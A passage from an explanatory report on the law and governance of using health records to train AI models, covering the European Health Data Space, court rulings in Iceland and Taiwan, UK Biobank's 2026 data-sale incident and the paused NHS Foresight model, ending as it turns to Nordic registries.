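3. The access body decides within three months, or six in complex cases. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the access body may extend it once by up to ten more.
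4. The developer works in a secure processing environment, the regulation's name for a secure research environment. The operator records who does what there.
5. The access body checks every download and releases only non-personal data.

The last step matters most for AI because a developer could train a model inside the environment and then be unable to take it out if the access body concludes that the model contains personal data. The regulation has no special test for whether a model contains personal data. Developers who extract personal data or try to identify patients face fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

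Developers must also report any significant finding about a person's health to the access body, which passes it to the holder of the records. The holder can tell the person or their doctor, under national rules, unless the person has asked not to know. It is unclear whether a model's prediction that someone has a high risk of dementia would count as a significant finding.

In place of consent, people get a right to opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their minds. The right has three limits:

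- It does not affect permits that the access body has already granted. Someone who objects a day too late may stay in a project for as long as its permit lasts.
- It works only where someone can find the person in the dataset. Holders need not collect extra information just to carry out an objection.
- A country may pass a law that overrides it for public health work, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest. Only public bodies with health tasks, or organisations working for a public authority, may use the override, and only if they cannot get the data another way in time.

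A government that commissioned a national model might be able to include the records of people who had opted out, because a company may work on behalf of a public authority. This would depend on national law and on whether the model needed those records. A developer would often find that need hard to show, since few people usually opt out.

The rules start in stages:

- **26 March 2027:** the regulation begins to apply, and countries must have named their access bodies.
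- **26 March 2029:** secondary use begins for most data, including care records, registers and biobanks.
- **26 March 2031:** genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health follow.

Britain is outside the system, though non-EU countries may apply to join from 2035.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would define research in law, confirm that research can be a legitimate interest, and reduce duties to inform people. According to Mondaq's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus package*, it would also confirm that data can be reused for research without a separate compatibility check.

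Europe's data protection authorities welcomed much of this in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, but asked for a clearer definition. The first draft from governments in the Council of the EU removed the new definitions of both personal data and scientific research, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) kept the principle that research is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data.

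Another proposal would have stated that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. The data protection authorities thought this unnecessary, and ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* reports that negotiators eventually rejected it. A further proposal would add an exception to Article 9 allowing developers to process sensitive data that remain in their training material. The authorities asked for clearer limits on what the exception covers.

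Even if it passes, the second proposal should change little for health-record models. It deals with residual sensitive data, such as a stranger's diagnosis in text collected for a chatbot. A developer who trains on hospital records uses sensitive data on purpose and would still need a ground such as the research condition.

The GDPR changes remain a proposal. A related package amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It covers the use of sensitive data to detect bias but does not change the GDPR's research rules.

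### Iceland's Supreme Court, 2003

Courts can still find that a law permitting use without consent does not protect people enough. In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed an act that allowed a private company to build a single database from the whole population's health records. The act presumed that people agreed unless they opted out. In January 2000 the government licensed deCODE genetics, a Reykjavik company, to build the database.

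Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked Iceland's medical director to keep her dead father's records out of the national health database. The director refused, because the database act let people object only for themselves. She sued, and on 27 November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled for her in case 151/2003. It held that she had a personal interest because her father's records could reveal hereditary traits she might share.

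The court then considered whether the act protected private life as the constitution required. The company would encrypt identity numbers, but the database could still include details such as age, place of residence, marital status and education alongside a person's medical history, which together could identify them. The act left safeguards against this largely to licence terms and supervisory bodies, but the court held that parliament had to set adequate safeguards in the law itself.

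The judgment gave Guðmundsdóttir the right to keep her father's records out of the database, but it did not make consent compulsory or strike down the whole act. Nobody built the database, and Parliament did not pass the stronger safeguards that might have revived it. In 2014 Parliament adopted a general law on health research, under which an ethics committee reviews individual studies and can allow researchers to use existing records without consent.

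### Taiwan's Constitutional Court, 2022

Taiwan's compulsory health insurance covers almost everyone, and the agency that runs it supplied claims records, with identities encrypted, for a research database. In 2012 a group of citizens, supported by the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, asked the agency to stop passing on their data for purposes other than insurance. The agency refused, and the Supreme Administrative Court ruled against the citizens in 2017.

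The Constitutional Court decided the case on 12 August 2022, in Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13. It upheld the provision of the Personal Data Protection Act that lets public bodies and academic institutions use health data for research without consent, provided that nobody can identify the individuals from the data. But it found three faults in the wider system:

- No independent body supervised the use of personal data.
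- The insurance law did not properly regulate how the agency stored the records in a database and supplied them to others.
- People had no way to stop the use of their data beyond its original purpose.

The court gave the authorities three years to correct these faults. If the legislature had not created a right to stop such use by then, people could directly demand that the agency stop it.

Like the Icelandic court, the Taiwanese judges did not require researchers to ask each person first. But they went further on opting out, treating the lack of any way to do so as a violation of privacy in itself. The European regulation lets people opt out, so under similar reasoning its weakest point would be the national laws that override that choice.

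Taiwan's legislature addressed supervision first, providing for an independent data protection commission in 2023 and passing further amendments on its powers in October 2025. The government also drafted a law on insurance data that included a right to opt out. The legislature had not passed it when the deadline expired in August 2025, so people could rely on the court's ruling to ask the agency to stop.

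## UK Biobank and the limits of volunteers' broad consent

UK Biobank asked people for consent before it used their records, unlike the authorities in Iceland and Taiwan. When its volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, they signed a form agreeing to health research in general, years before anyone trained a model like Delphi-2M on their records. In 2026 UK Biobank discovered that people were offering some of the volunteers' data for sale.

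### What the volunteers signed

In UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006), each volunteer gave permission for the long-term use of their medical records "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". They gave up all rights to their blood and urine samples and accepted that they would not profit if research led to "commercial development of a new treatment". They could withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

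UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) told volunteers that they could not agree to some types of research and refuse others. Approved researchers, who might work abroad or in "commercial companies looking for new treatments", would use their information "in an anonymised form". UK Biobank promised to remove identifying details so that the data "cannot be traced back to you", and not to give insurers or employers any individual's information. A supplement, the *Further Information Leaflet* (2009), extended access to "pharmaceutical and other health-based companies" and warned that it was "impossible to predict all of the uses" of the samples.

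Participants consented to join a study, but UK Biobank's legal basis for processing their data under data protection law is the public interest. It still commits to keeping to what participants signed.

### Whether the wording covers AI and commercial use

Training a model to predict disease fits UK Biobank's stated purpose. UK Biobank told volunteers that researchers would study why some people develop particular diseases, and that the work would go on for decades. Someone who agreed to that has little reason to object just because the method is new. It also matters little that Delphi-2M is a generative model, since it produces synthetic health histories in order to study real ones.

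The promise of anonymity is a bigger difficulty. In a report published in June 2026, UK Biobank's Oversight Committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce participants' data (UK Biobank, 2026). If that happened, the research would be within the consent but would still break the promise of anonymity made alongside it. The consent therefore covers a model only if outsiders cannot extract individuals' data from it, which no volunteer or ethics committee could have judged in 2006. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, notes concerns about using the original broad consent for new kinds of analysis.

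The consent partly covers commercial use. Volunteers knew that a company might profit from a treatment. A company selling software that predicts disease would probably count as "health-based", but a volunteer who read only the main leaflet would have expected companies looking for treatments.

Sharing data with insurers is the most disputed case. The Observer's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* reports that UK Biobank promised in 2002 not to give insurers data, and that its website once ruled out even anonymised data. UK Biobank replied that it had clearly explained data sharing at recruitment, and that commercial researchers included those at insurance companies. Its leaflet, however, ruled out giving insurers "any individual's information". UK Biobank can argue that this does not cover research datasets without names, but that is a narrow reading, because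 such datasets have a row for each individual.

Participants can't refuse one use of their data and still allow the others. Thirty-one people withdrew after press reports about insurers, and another 166 withdrew after reports about access by researchers in China.

### How researchers get the data

A research group goes through these steps:

1. Its institution shows a record of legitimate health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. UK Biobank's staff check the background of each researcher.
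2. The group describes its project, explains why it is health-related and in the public interest, and lists the data it needs.
3. UK Biobank reviews the application and may consult its ethics advisers or a panel of participants.
4. The institution signs a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that usually lasts three years. It forbids selling the data or passing them on, and requires the institution to delete them at the end.
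5. The group reports every year, publishes its findings and returns its results for others to use.

UK Biobank's ethics approval covers researchers, so they don't need their own. At first, they asked for specific data to test a stated hypothesis. In 2016 and 2017, UK Biobank began giving broad datasets to exploratory projects without changing the participants' consent form. Models that learn from whole medical histories need this kind of access.

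Until 2024, approved researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded the data and worked on their own computers. Whole-genome sequences were too large to download, so in 2021 UK Biobank opened the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud system where researchers could analyse them. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for all data and marked its own files as non-downloadable.

Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked what was in them. Someone could copy participants' rows into a new table and export it as their own analysis. UK Biobank's rules and training forbade this, but the platform did not prevent it.

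The campaign group medConfidential, in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, points out that UK Biobank used its own version of the Five Safes. The official rule on safe outputs requires staff to screen results before they leave, but UK Biobank accepted a review of researchers' publications instead. For safe settings, it accepted a contract with strict security terms. By the official definitions, the download system failed both rules, and the platform still failed the rule on outputs.

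UK Biobank knew about this gap. In the Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), the science minister, Patrick Vallance, said that UK Biobank was required in 2024 to install an "airlock", a check on every file leaving the platform. The government asked for one again on 26 January. UK Biobank had estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and was buying an automated system instead.

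### Records on GitHub

Researchers had already exposed participants' data by accident. Journals often require them to publish their code, and some uploaded the data along with it to GitHub, a code-sharing website. In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported dozens of such cases. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people.

The newspaper also tested whether it could find one person in the data. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a volunteer gave a reporter some personal details, and the reporter found the volunteer's hospital diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and the details of one major operation.

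Rough arithmetic shows why a month and year of birth and the details of one operation were enough to identify a participant. UK Biobank mostly recruited people aged 40 to 69 over about four years, so their births span some 400 months, with an average of about 1,250 participants born in each. If one person in a thousand has had a particular operation, only one or two of those 1,250 are likely to have had it, and the date of the operation would usually distinguish between them.

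The test was limited because the volunteer cooperated and the reporter could check the match with them. A stranger who did not know whether someone had joined UK Biobank might match them to another participant with the same birth month and operation. But family and colleagues may know that someone takes part, and with the file they could learn every other diagnosis it lists for that participant, including ones the participant had kept private.

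UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026) that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". This is weak reassurance because anyone who looked up a neighbour would have no reason to report it. Lord Tarassenko, a participant who has also led research on the data, told the Lords that the probability of re-identification was very low. Vallance said it was increasingly possible to come close to identifying people in large datasets, and called this "a very real risk".

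In a BMJ editorial of 14 April 2026, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley, who study data privacy and ethics at Oxford and Yale, accused UK Biobank of playing down the exposure. They counted at least 80 legal notices demanding that websites remove data, and noted that the ICO treats data as personal if someone could re-identify people using public sources and ordinary investigative techniques. If they are right, researchers received data that was less anonymous than the data volunteers had read about.

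### The April 2026 listings

On the day that editorial appeared, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba where consumers sell to each other. UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 related listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' data.

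UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April and the government on 20 April. Alibaba then removed the listings, with help from the British and Chinese governments.

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told MPs on 23 April that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). UK Biobank had told him that the data held no names, addresses, contact details or telephone numbers. The government did not believe that anyone had bought the data, and had asked UK Biobank to stop all access until it could prevent such downloads. The platform closed that morning.

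An opposition MP asked what the data did contain. Murray could say only what UK Biobank's datasets may include, according to the record that Parallel Parliament (2026) publishes:

- sex, age, and month and year of birth
- the date of the assessment visit
- socioeconomic status and work environment
- sleep, diet and other habits
- blood test results
- mental health and later illnesses

He could not promise that nobody would be identified, but said identifying someone would take "a very advanced" use of the data. A month earlier, the *Guardian* had identified a volunteer from their birth month and an operation they had undergone.

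Murray also rejected the word "leak", calling the event a "legitimate download" by accredited organisations that then broke the terms of use. But according to the Oversight Committee's account, published six weeks later, hospitals explained two of the three listings, and both came from people who had no right to be on the platform.

| What the seller offered | Hospital | What UK Biobank learned |
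|---|---|---|
| Coded health records of all 500,000 participants | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login and exported the data |
| Code for extracting protein measures, with a screenshot of participants' data | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital | The screenshot matched their project, but the dataset that Chao-Yang examined matched a project at a Shanghai hospital. Nobody has explained this |
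| Data that the listing barely described | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |

Analysts traced the data by comparing samples and screenshots with what UK Biobank had supplied to each project. On 28 April, Vallance told the Lords which hospitals were behind the first two listings, so early accounts list three institutions and omit the fourth, Tongji. UK Biobank banned all four, though it may reconsider the bans on the two behind the second listing.

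The statement that nobody bought the data is hard to test. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of the Tongji data, so an outsider could get data from that seller. Vallance also said that new listings had appeared since the first ones were removed, and that more could come from data researchers had downloaded before 2024.

Many participants heard the news from the media. UK Biobank had lost touch with some participants. It sent about 313,000 emails and 112,000 letters between 28 April and 7 May. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those it contacted.

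### The Oversight Committee's findings

UK Biobank's board set up the committee the day after Murray's statement. All five members already sat on other UK Biobank committees, and one chaired the committee that oversees access to the data. An outside risk expert advised them. Their report is still critical, though they acknowledge that they relied heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank and had little chance to check it.

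The committee found that UK Biobank had been too slow to police researchers' use of the data. UK Biobank had missed the listings in its own monitoring and might never have known about them without the anonymous email. Staff began to investigate within about an hour, but the full board didn't hear about the listings until a week later.

It also found a larger problem than Xianyu. Of the roughly 1,500 institutions that had downloaded data before the 2024 change, about 700 had not confirmed deleting it when their contracts ended. Another 200 or so had exemptions that let them keep data outside the platform.

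The committee made nine recommendations:

1. Report incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of security.
4. Review how researchers get access and how to punish misuse.
5. Create a security team that searches for exposed data.
6. Make researchers delete downloaded data, and audit whether they have.
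7. Check files before they leave the platform, by hand at first.
8. Commission research into re-identification, including by new AI models.
9. Decide again how much risk of losing data the board will accept.

The seventh would probably have stopped the April exports. The sixth matters more for data that has already got out, but it can't affect copies strangers have made. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher says it is already too late for data leaked online.

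UK Biobank apologised and accepted all nine. It had told researchers that the platform would reopen in early May, but BioNews reported a phased reopening from September. In November Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese report, described plans to vet researchers and institutions more strictly and look more actively for violations. The reopening was still under way in December, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a briefing on what they could now export from the platform. UK Biobank expects the automated checks in the first half of 2027.

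The ICO is also investigating whether anyone outside UK Biobank committed a crime by taking or selling the data.

### Government guidance on genomic data

On 2 July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, which sets expectations for how organisations make genomic data available to approved users. BioNews reports that it centres on the Five Safes. Ministers had been working on guidance before the listings appeared, partly to align the security policies of Britain's main holders of genomic data.

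If the guidance covered only genomes, it would not have addressed the whole of the April problem. The listings offered tables of health data, and researchers could never download UK Biobank's whole-genome sequences. A genome is also hard to use against a participant, because an attacker needs another sample of that person's DNA for comparison. A person's birth date and list of operations are much easier to obtain.

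### Linking GP records

GP records would make UK Biobank more useful for training models, because GPs diagnose and treat many conditions that never reach a hospital. Volunteers agreed in writing to the use of their GP records, but UK Biobank long had them for only about 230,000 volunteers, or 45 percent. medConfidential (2026) argues that UK Biobank had no legal basis for collecting even those.

In February 2026 Wes Streeting, as health secretary, signed a direction that lets NHS England supply the remaining volunteers' GP records for linking to UK Biobank. According to medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), the records come from a dataset that the NHS built during the COVID-19 pandemic and promised to use only for pandemic purposes. GPs had no say, because NHS England already held the data.

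This objection is fairly weak for people in UK Biobank, who gave permission for access to their medical records and might be surprised to learn that researchers did not have them. It is stronger for everyone else in the pandemic dataset, because they signed nothing and the direction shows that a minister can change what their records are used for.

The new GP data had not reached the platform when the listings appeared. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed in 2025 to keep the data off the platform until UK Biobank could check what researchers took out. UK Biobank had not yet built this check, called an airlock, for the data it already held. It expects the platform to be ready by the end of 2027 for NHS England to assess as a secure data environment, the NHS's term for a secure research environment.

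### Whether the science was worth the risk

Rocher and Morley argue that careless handling of data damages research. They cite Care.data, a plan for a central database of English GP records that collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out. If people withdraw again, developers will train models on other countries' data that may work badly for British patients. Ethnic minorities could suffer most, because they are among the least willing to share their records.

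UK Biobank's participants volunteered to help research, and few have left. Patients whose records are included by default may be less forgiving, and a scandal at UK Biobank could put them off sharing data with the NHS.

Defenders of UK Biobank point to the research that open access has produced. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, told the Science Media Centre that researchers have published more than 18,000 papers using the data and contributed to advances in cancer, heart disease and dementia. He argues that restricting access would delay discoveries and harm patients in ways nobody sees. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who strongly praised the Oversight Committee's report, uses the data and is named on a patent partly derived from them. Both men know the value of the resource better than most people, but they also have reasons to want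 it open.

The number of papers shows how much researchers use the data, but not how much patients have gained or whether researchers needed their own copies. Vallance told the Lords that most British resources of this kind, and probably all except UK Biobank, use secure platforms. Rocher would go further and follow OpenSAFELY's model, where researchers send their code to the records and never receive the data.

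UK Biobank answers that no such platform existed when it opened in 2012. That explains the early downloads, but not why it let researchers keep downloading most of the data for three years after it had a platform in 2021.

The strongest case for exceptions comes from people who train models. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, says that building an image model can take months of computing on specialised chips, which isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform. She wants imaging researchers to keep their exemption and says the work will stop without it. A model as small as Delphi-2M should be much easier to train on the platform, but developers of larger models could ask for the same exemption. Each exemption puts another copy of participants' data on a computer outside UK Biobank's control. About 700 institutions have not shown that they complied with the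 same kind of contract that would protect those copies.

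## NHS records in England and the paused Foresight model

Most patients in England have never signed a consent form like UK Biobank's. Their doctors owe them a duty of confidence, and researchers who want their records need a legal way around it. A team in London found one and trained a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people. The project's partners announced the model on 7 May 2025. About a month later NHS England, which runs the health service, paused the project because GPs objected that they had supplied the data only for COVID-19 research.

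### Three legal routes around the duty of confidence

Nobody can easily ask 57 million people to agree, and doctors use the public-interest exception to confidentiality mainly for particular cases, such as a patient who threatens to hurt someone. National projects therefore depend on statute, which offers three main routes:

1. **Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006** lets the Health Secretary set the duty aside for medical purposes. For research, the Health Research Authority decides each application on the advice of its Confidentiality Advisory Group. Applicants must show that they cannot practicably ask patients or work with anonymous data.
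2. **The Control of Patient Information Regulations 2002** let the Health Secretary order NHS bodies to share confidential information to control infectious disease, as happened in March 2020.
3. **The Health and Social Care Act 2012** lets the Health Secretary direct NHS England to collect data, and NHS England can then require GPs to supply them. A GP who complies does not breach confidence.

Foresight's GP records came through the third route. In 2020 the Health Secretary directed NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, to collect GP data for the pandemic. According to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, the dataset holds the whole coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out at their practice. GPs had to hand it over, on the understanding that researchers would use it only for COVID-19.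 NHS England also promised that a panel with members from doctors' professional bodies would review applications to use GP data.

### What the two opt-outs cover

Patients in England can object in two ways. A Type 1 opt-out, which Anna would register at her GP practice, stops the practice from sharing her identifiable record for anything except her own care. The national data opt-out, which she can set in the NHS App, tells health bodies not to use her confidential information for research and planning. It works best against the first route: researchers who receive identifiable records under section 251 must normally leave her out. It does not cover:

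- studies she has agreed to join, such as UK Biobank
- information that the law requires an organisation to supply, including GP records that NHS England collects under a direction
- work to control infectious disease
- disclosures that an overriding public interest justifies
- data that count as anonymous under the ICO's code of practice

The last exception matters most for training models. NHS England replaces each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code and labels the result anonymised. medConfidential objects that the label refers to a 2012 ICO code, and that the ICO's newer guidance treats such data as personal. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The data omits her children's birth dates but keeps the dates of her deliveries. About 1,500 women give birth in England on an average day, and their next deliveries are spread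 over several years, so only one or two of them are likely to share her second date. A third date almost always singles out one woman, and her code links it to the rest of her record.

Anna could therefore have registered a national opt-out and still be in Foresight's training data. According to medConfidential, NHS England did not apply the opt-out to pandemic work, which was legitimate if the work really was about the pandemic. If people in the dataset opted out at the national rate of 5.7 percent, about three million of them had asked the NHS not to use their information for research. A Type 1 opt-out would have kept Anna's GP record out of the training data, but not her hospital admissions.

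NHS England tells patients in its AI guidance that they have the right to ask for their information not to be used, and advises them to speak to the professionals caring for them. Those professionals could not have warned Anna about Foresight, because their own representatives did not know about it.

### How the team trained Foresight

Researchers at University College London and King's College London had already built a version of Foresight on hospital records, including those of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital. The national version tested the same idea on far more data. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. That is about 175 events per person, compared with four in Anna's invented record. The researchers' own figures differ. In the slides *Foresight*,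 Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025) count 57 million people and about 8 billion events, while in the poster *Foresight-SDE*, Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues count 51 million people and 13 billion events. The dataset may have changed between versions.

Foresight works much like Delphi-2M, predicting the next event in a sequence of codes, but its vocabulary also includes operations and medicines. Special tokens mark the calendar year and the patient's age. Foresight has 243 million parameters, about 110 times as many as Delphi-2M, and the team trained it from scratch instead of adapting a language model. Training took four days on eight graphics processors.

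All of this happened inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the finished model stayed there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing, and NHS England says that neither company could access the data, the model or its outputs. Judging by Foresight, developers who work with coded records have much less need than imaging researchers to take copies of the data away, even when the records cover a whole country.

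The team planned to test how well the model predicted about 1,500 diseases, both in 2023 and in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection. It would compare the results with those of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, applied to each patient's codes without their order. It would also check whether accuracy differed by age, sex, ethnicity and phase of the pandemic.

### The GPs' objection and the pause

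On 29 May 2025 the Joint GP IT Committee emailed NHS England, asking it to report itself to the ICO and to stop processing the data in the meantime. The committee represents the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), and the GPs' professional body, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). In Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research was training an AI model. RCGP (2025) published a statement by its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, who wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

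NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England defended the "strict governance and controls" that kept the data secure, but the GPs' main complaint was about permission.

NHS England also looked at how Foresight had been approved. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that acts as the national institute for health data science, runs a centre with the British Heart Foundation. In 2020 that centre obtained access to NHS data for a project on COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease. A board at the centre then approved more than 100 further projects, which ran under the same agreement. One was Foresight, which started in 2023, after the emergency rules had wound down.

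According to medConfidential, minutes from 5 June 2025 record that NHS England ended this arrangement and suspended Foresight. It sent the centre's pending projects to its own independent Advisory Group for Data, which declined to support most of them a week later. This is good evidence that the centre's board had applied a lower standard than the group would have, but it does not show how the group would have judged Foresight, which it never reviewed.

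### What the regulator decided

medConfidential sent its complaint on 6 July 2025, when the ICO was already looking into one from the BMA. It argued that NHS England and HDR UK had skipped the promised reviews, left Foresight out of the public register of data uses and treated personal data as anonymous. It also questioned who had been in charge.

The ICO does not appear to have published a decision. When someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO (2025) withheld part of it. The only public account of the outcome comes from the campaign group medConfidential, which is openly hostile to the project. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential reports that HDR UK told the regulator it made no decisions about access, and that the ICO accepted that NHS England was the sole controller, so the complaint against HDR UK did not proceed. It also reports that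 the ICO accepted Foresight as a COVID-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's word for it.

If that account is right, the ICO never examined the purpose for itself. medConfidential thinks the finding about control was wrong too, partly because the team's later preprint directs data requests to HDR UK's centre. That is weak evidence, but the centre's written procedures are stronger, because they let its board approve or reject each project.

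### The August 2026 preprint

The team posted a preprint about the project in August 2026. According to the preprint, as quoted by medConfidential, the researchers had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full training dataset, and had generated predictions of direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes. They had also calculated overall measures of accuracy, but had not yet asked NHS England to check and release them.

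The Foresight preprint contains no accuracy results, as medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) points out, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the model beats a simple method. This matters ethically as well as scientifically, because the easy-rescue argument depends on large benefits. medConfidential also notes that the preprint's list of datasets omits the NHS's best ethnicity data, although the preprint emphasises how well the model represents the population.

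medConfidential asks what the launch publicity rested on if no results had left the environment. It offers three answers: the team has checked results it can produce, the claims rested on nothing, or someone broke the rules on outputs. It overlooks a fourth. In the launch announcement, Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, based his hopes on the earlier model trained in two NHS trusts, and most of the claims were about what the national model could do. NHS England went further when it wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

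No public account of Foresight describes a test for memorization. The evaluation plan in the slides covers accuracy, calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates) and differences between groups, but not attempts to extract individual records. medConfidential complained in 2025 that the project had not assessed how it would show that the model contained no personal data. With about four parameters per person, Foresight cannot store everyone's history, but it could still retain a few unusual ones. Keeping the model inside the environment limits the danger because only approved researchers can query it, but a test becomes essential if anyone wants to take it out.

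### The researchers' defence

The team defends Foresight by pointing out that patient data and the model never left NHS control and that members of the public helped to review the project. Chris Tomlinson, who led the research, also argues that a model can serve all patients only if it has learned from all of them, including ethnic minorities and people with rare diseases whom smaller studies often miss. Luc Rocher, who later criticised UK Biobank's security, welcomed the privacy controls, according to pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*.

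The researchers say they kept to the purpose of studying COVID-19. The pandemic delayed care for almost every illness, so anyone measuring its indirect effects has to look at many diseases. This is a reasonable argument for the tests they planned, but it is less convincing as a description of the whole project. Tomlinson told The Independent that the team was also testing how well the model generalised to other outcomes, including more than 1,000 conditions. Only one of the three aims listed in the slides mentions COVID-19. The other two are to show that the NHS can train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about how it should use such data.

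### Lawfulness, purpose or transparency

Transparency is the clearest failure. GPs' leaders did not know what their data was being used for, and the official register had no entry describing Foresight. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, a version of the launch announcement, mentions the COVID-19 restriction once, near the end, in a sentence about expanding the model's scope. The public also heard conflicting descriptions of the data, which NHS England called de-identified and a senior British Heart Foundation official called anonymous. Of these two categories, only anonymous data falls outside data protection law.

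The failure to keep the data to its permitted purpose is more debatable but more fundamental. Foresight learned to predict any code in its vocabulary, so only rules about who could use the model, and for what, could restrict it to COVID-19. GPs could once check whether a study kept to its purpose by reading its title, but now that depended on how the people holding the model behaved.

The project's legality is unsettled, largely because it depends on the project's purpose. The GDPR's presumption in favour of research does not remove the limits on a dataset that GPs had to supply for the pandemic. If training a general model fell outside those limits, there was no legal ground for setting aside the duty of confidentiality and no reason to ignore the national opt-out. Even the campaigners accept that the team could have done the project properly. That same spring, NHS England had written to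 practices about opening OpenSAFELY, which also began as a COVID-19 platform, to other research. The Foresight team could have waited for a similar change.

Mistakes of this kind can still be fixed while the model is inside NHS England's secure data environment. Training took only four days, so NHS England could require a new version trained without the records of people who had opted out.

### What changes for patients who object

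The government announced the Health Data Research Service in 2025 to give researchers secure access to health data. According to the launch announcement for Foresight, one of the service's purposes is to make projects like Foresight "much easier to support". medConfidential says the service has funding for only five years. Quicker approval would mean more models, but it would not by itself give objectors more say. If the service treats coded records as anonymous, as NHS England has, the training data for those models will also include the records of people who set the national opt-out. medConfidential wants the NHS to leave out everyone who objects and to list every project in the NHS App, which would at least let Anna see how researchers had used her record.

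Ministers can already loosen the old limits, as Wes Streeting did when he released pandemic data on UK Biobank's volunteers. According to medConfidential, the Health Bill of 2026 would go further and let one part of the UK receive data on all of it and use that data under local rules. England's national opt-out does not extend to Scotland or Wales, so an English patient's objection would protect her there only if the law required the recipient to honour it.

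Control of GP records may also change. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a GP trainee in London, warns of a proposed shift in control from clinicians to politicians. The Type 1 opt-out works by stopping a GP practice from sharing a patient's records, so this shift would weaken it unless the law preserved the opt-out. The shift would also remove a check that worked in 2025. Hawthorne began the RCGP's objection to Foresight with the words "As data controllers", and GPs who no longer controlled the records would have less standing to object again.

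## Nordic registries and research without consent

Foresight ran into trouble because GPs had supplied records for one purpose and researchers seemed to be using them for another. Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Norway have laws that let scientists reuse official records on the whole population, usually without asking the people in them. Those records cover much more than health.

### How one number joins the registers

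Everyone who settles in one of these countries gets a personal identity number. Sweden introduced its number in 1947, and the other three followed in the 1960s. Denmark's number has ten digits. The first six give the person's date of birth, and the last is odd for men and even for women. Hospitals, pharmacies, employers, schools and the tax office all use a person's number, so it appears in registers that different bodies built for different reasons.

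If Anna had lived in Denmark, a researcher could get her joined record in four steps:

1. The hospital register lists her angina under her number, the prescription register lists her diabetes drugs, and other registers list her income and education.
2. Statistics Denmark replaces the number with a meaningless code, using the same code in every table.
3. It matches the rows by code and sorts them by date.
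4. The researcher analyses the joined table on Statistics Denmark's system, without seeing her number, name or address.

A shared number lets researchers follow individuals for decades without interviewing or recruiting anyone, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the secondary use of health and social data*. Without one, researchers have to match people by name, birth date and address, and they lose track of some who move or marry.

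A joined record is also easier to trace to a person, because a former colleague who knows nothing about Anna's health may remember her job, her town and the month she changed employer.

Asking millions of people for consent would be slow, and some have died or emigrated. Instead, each country has set its own rules under the GDPR's research condition.

### Denmark

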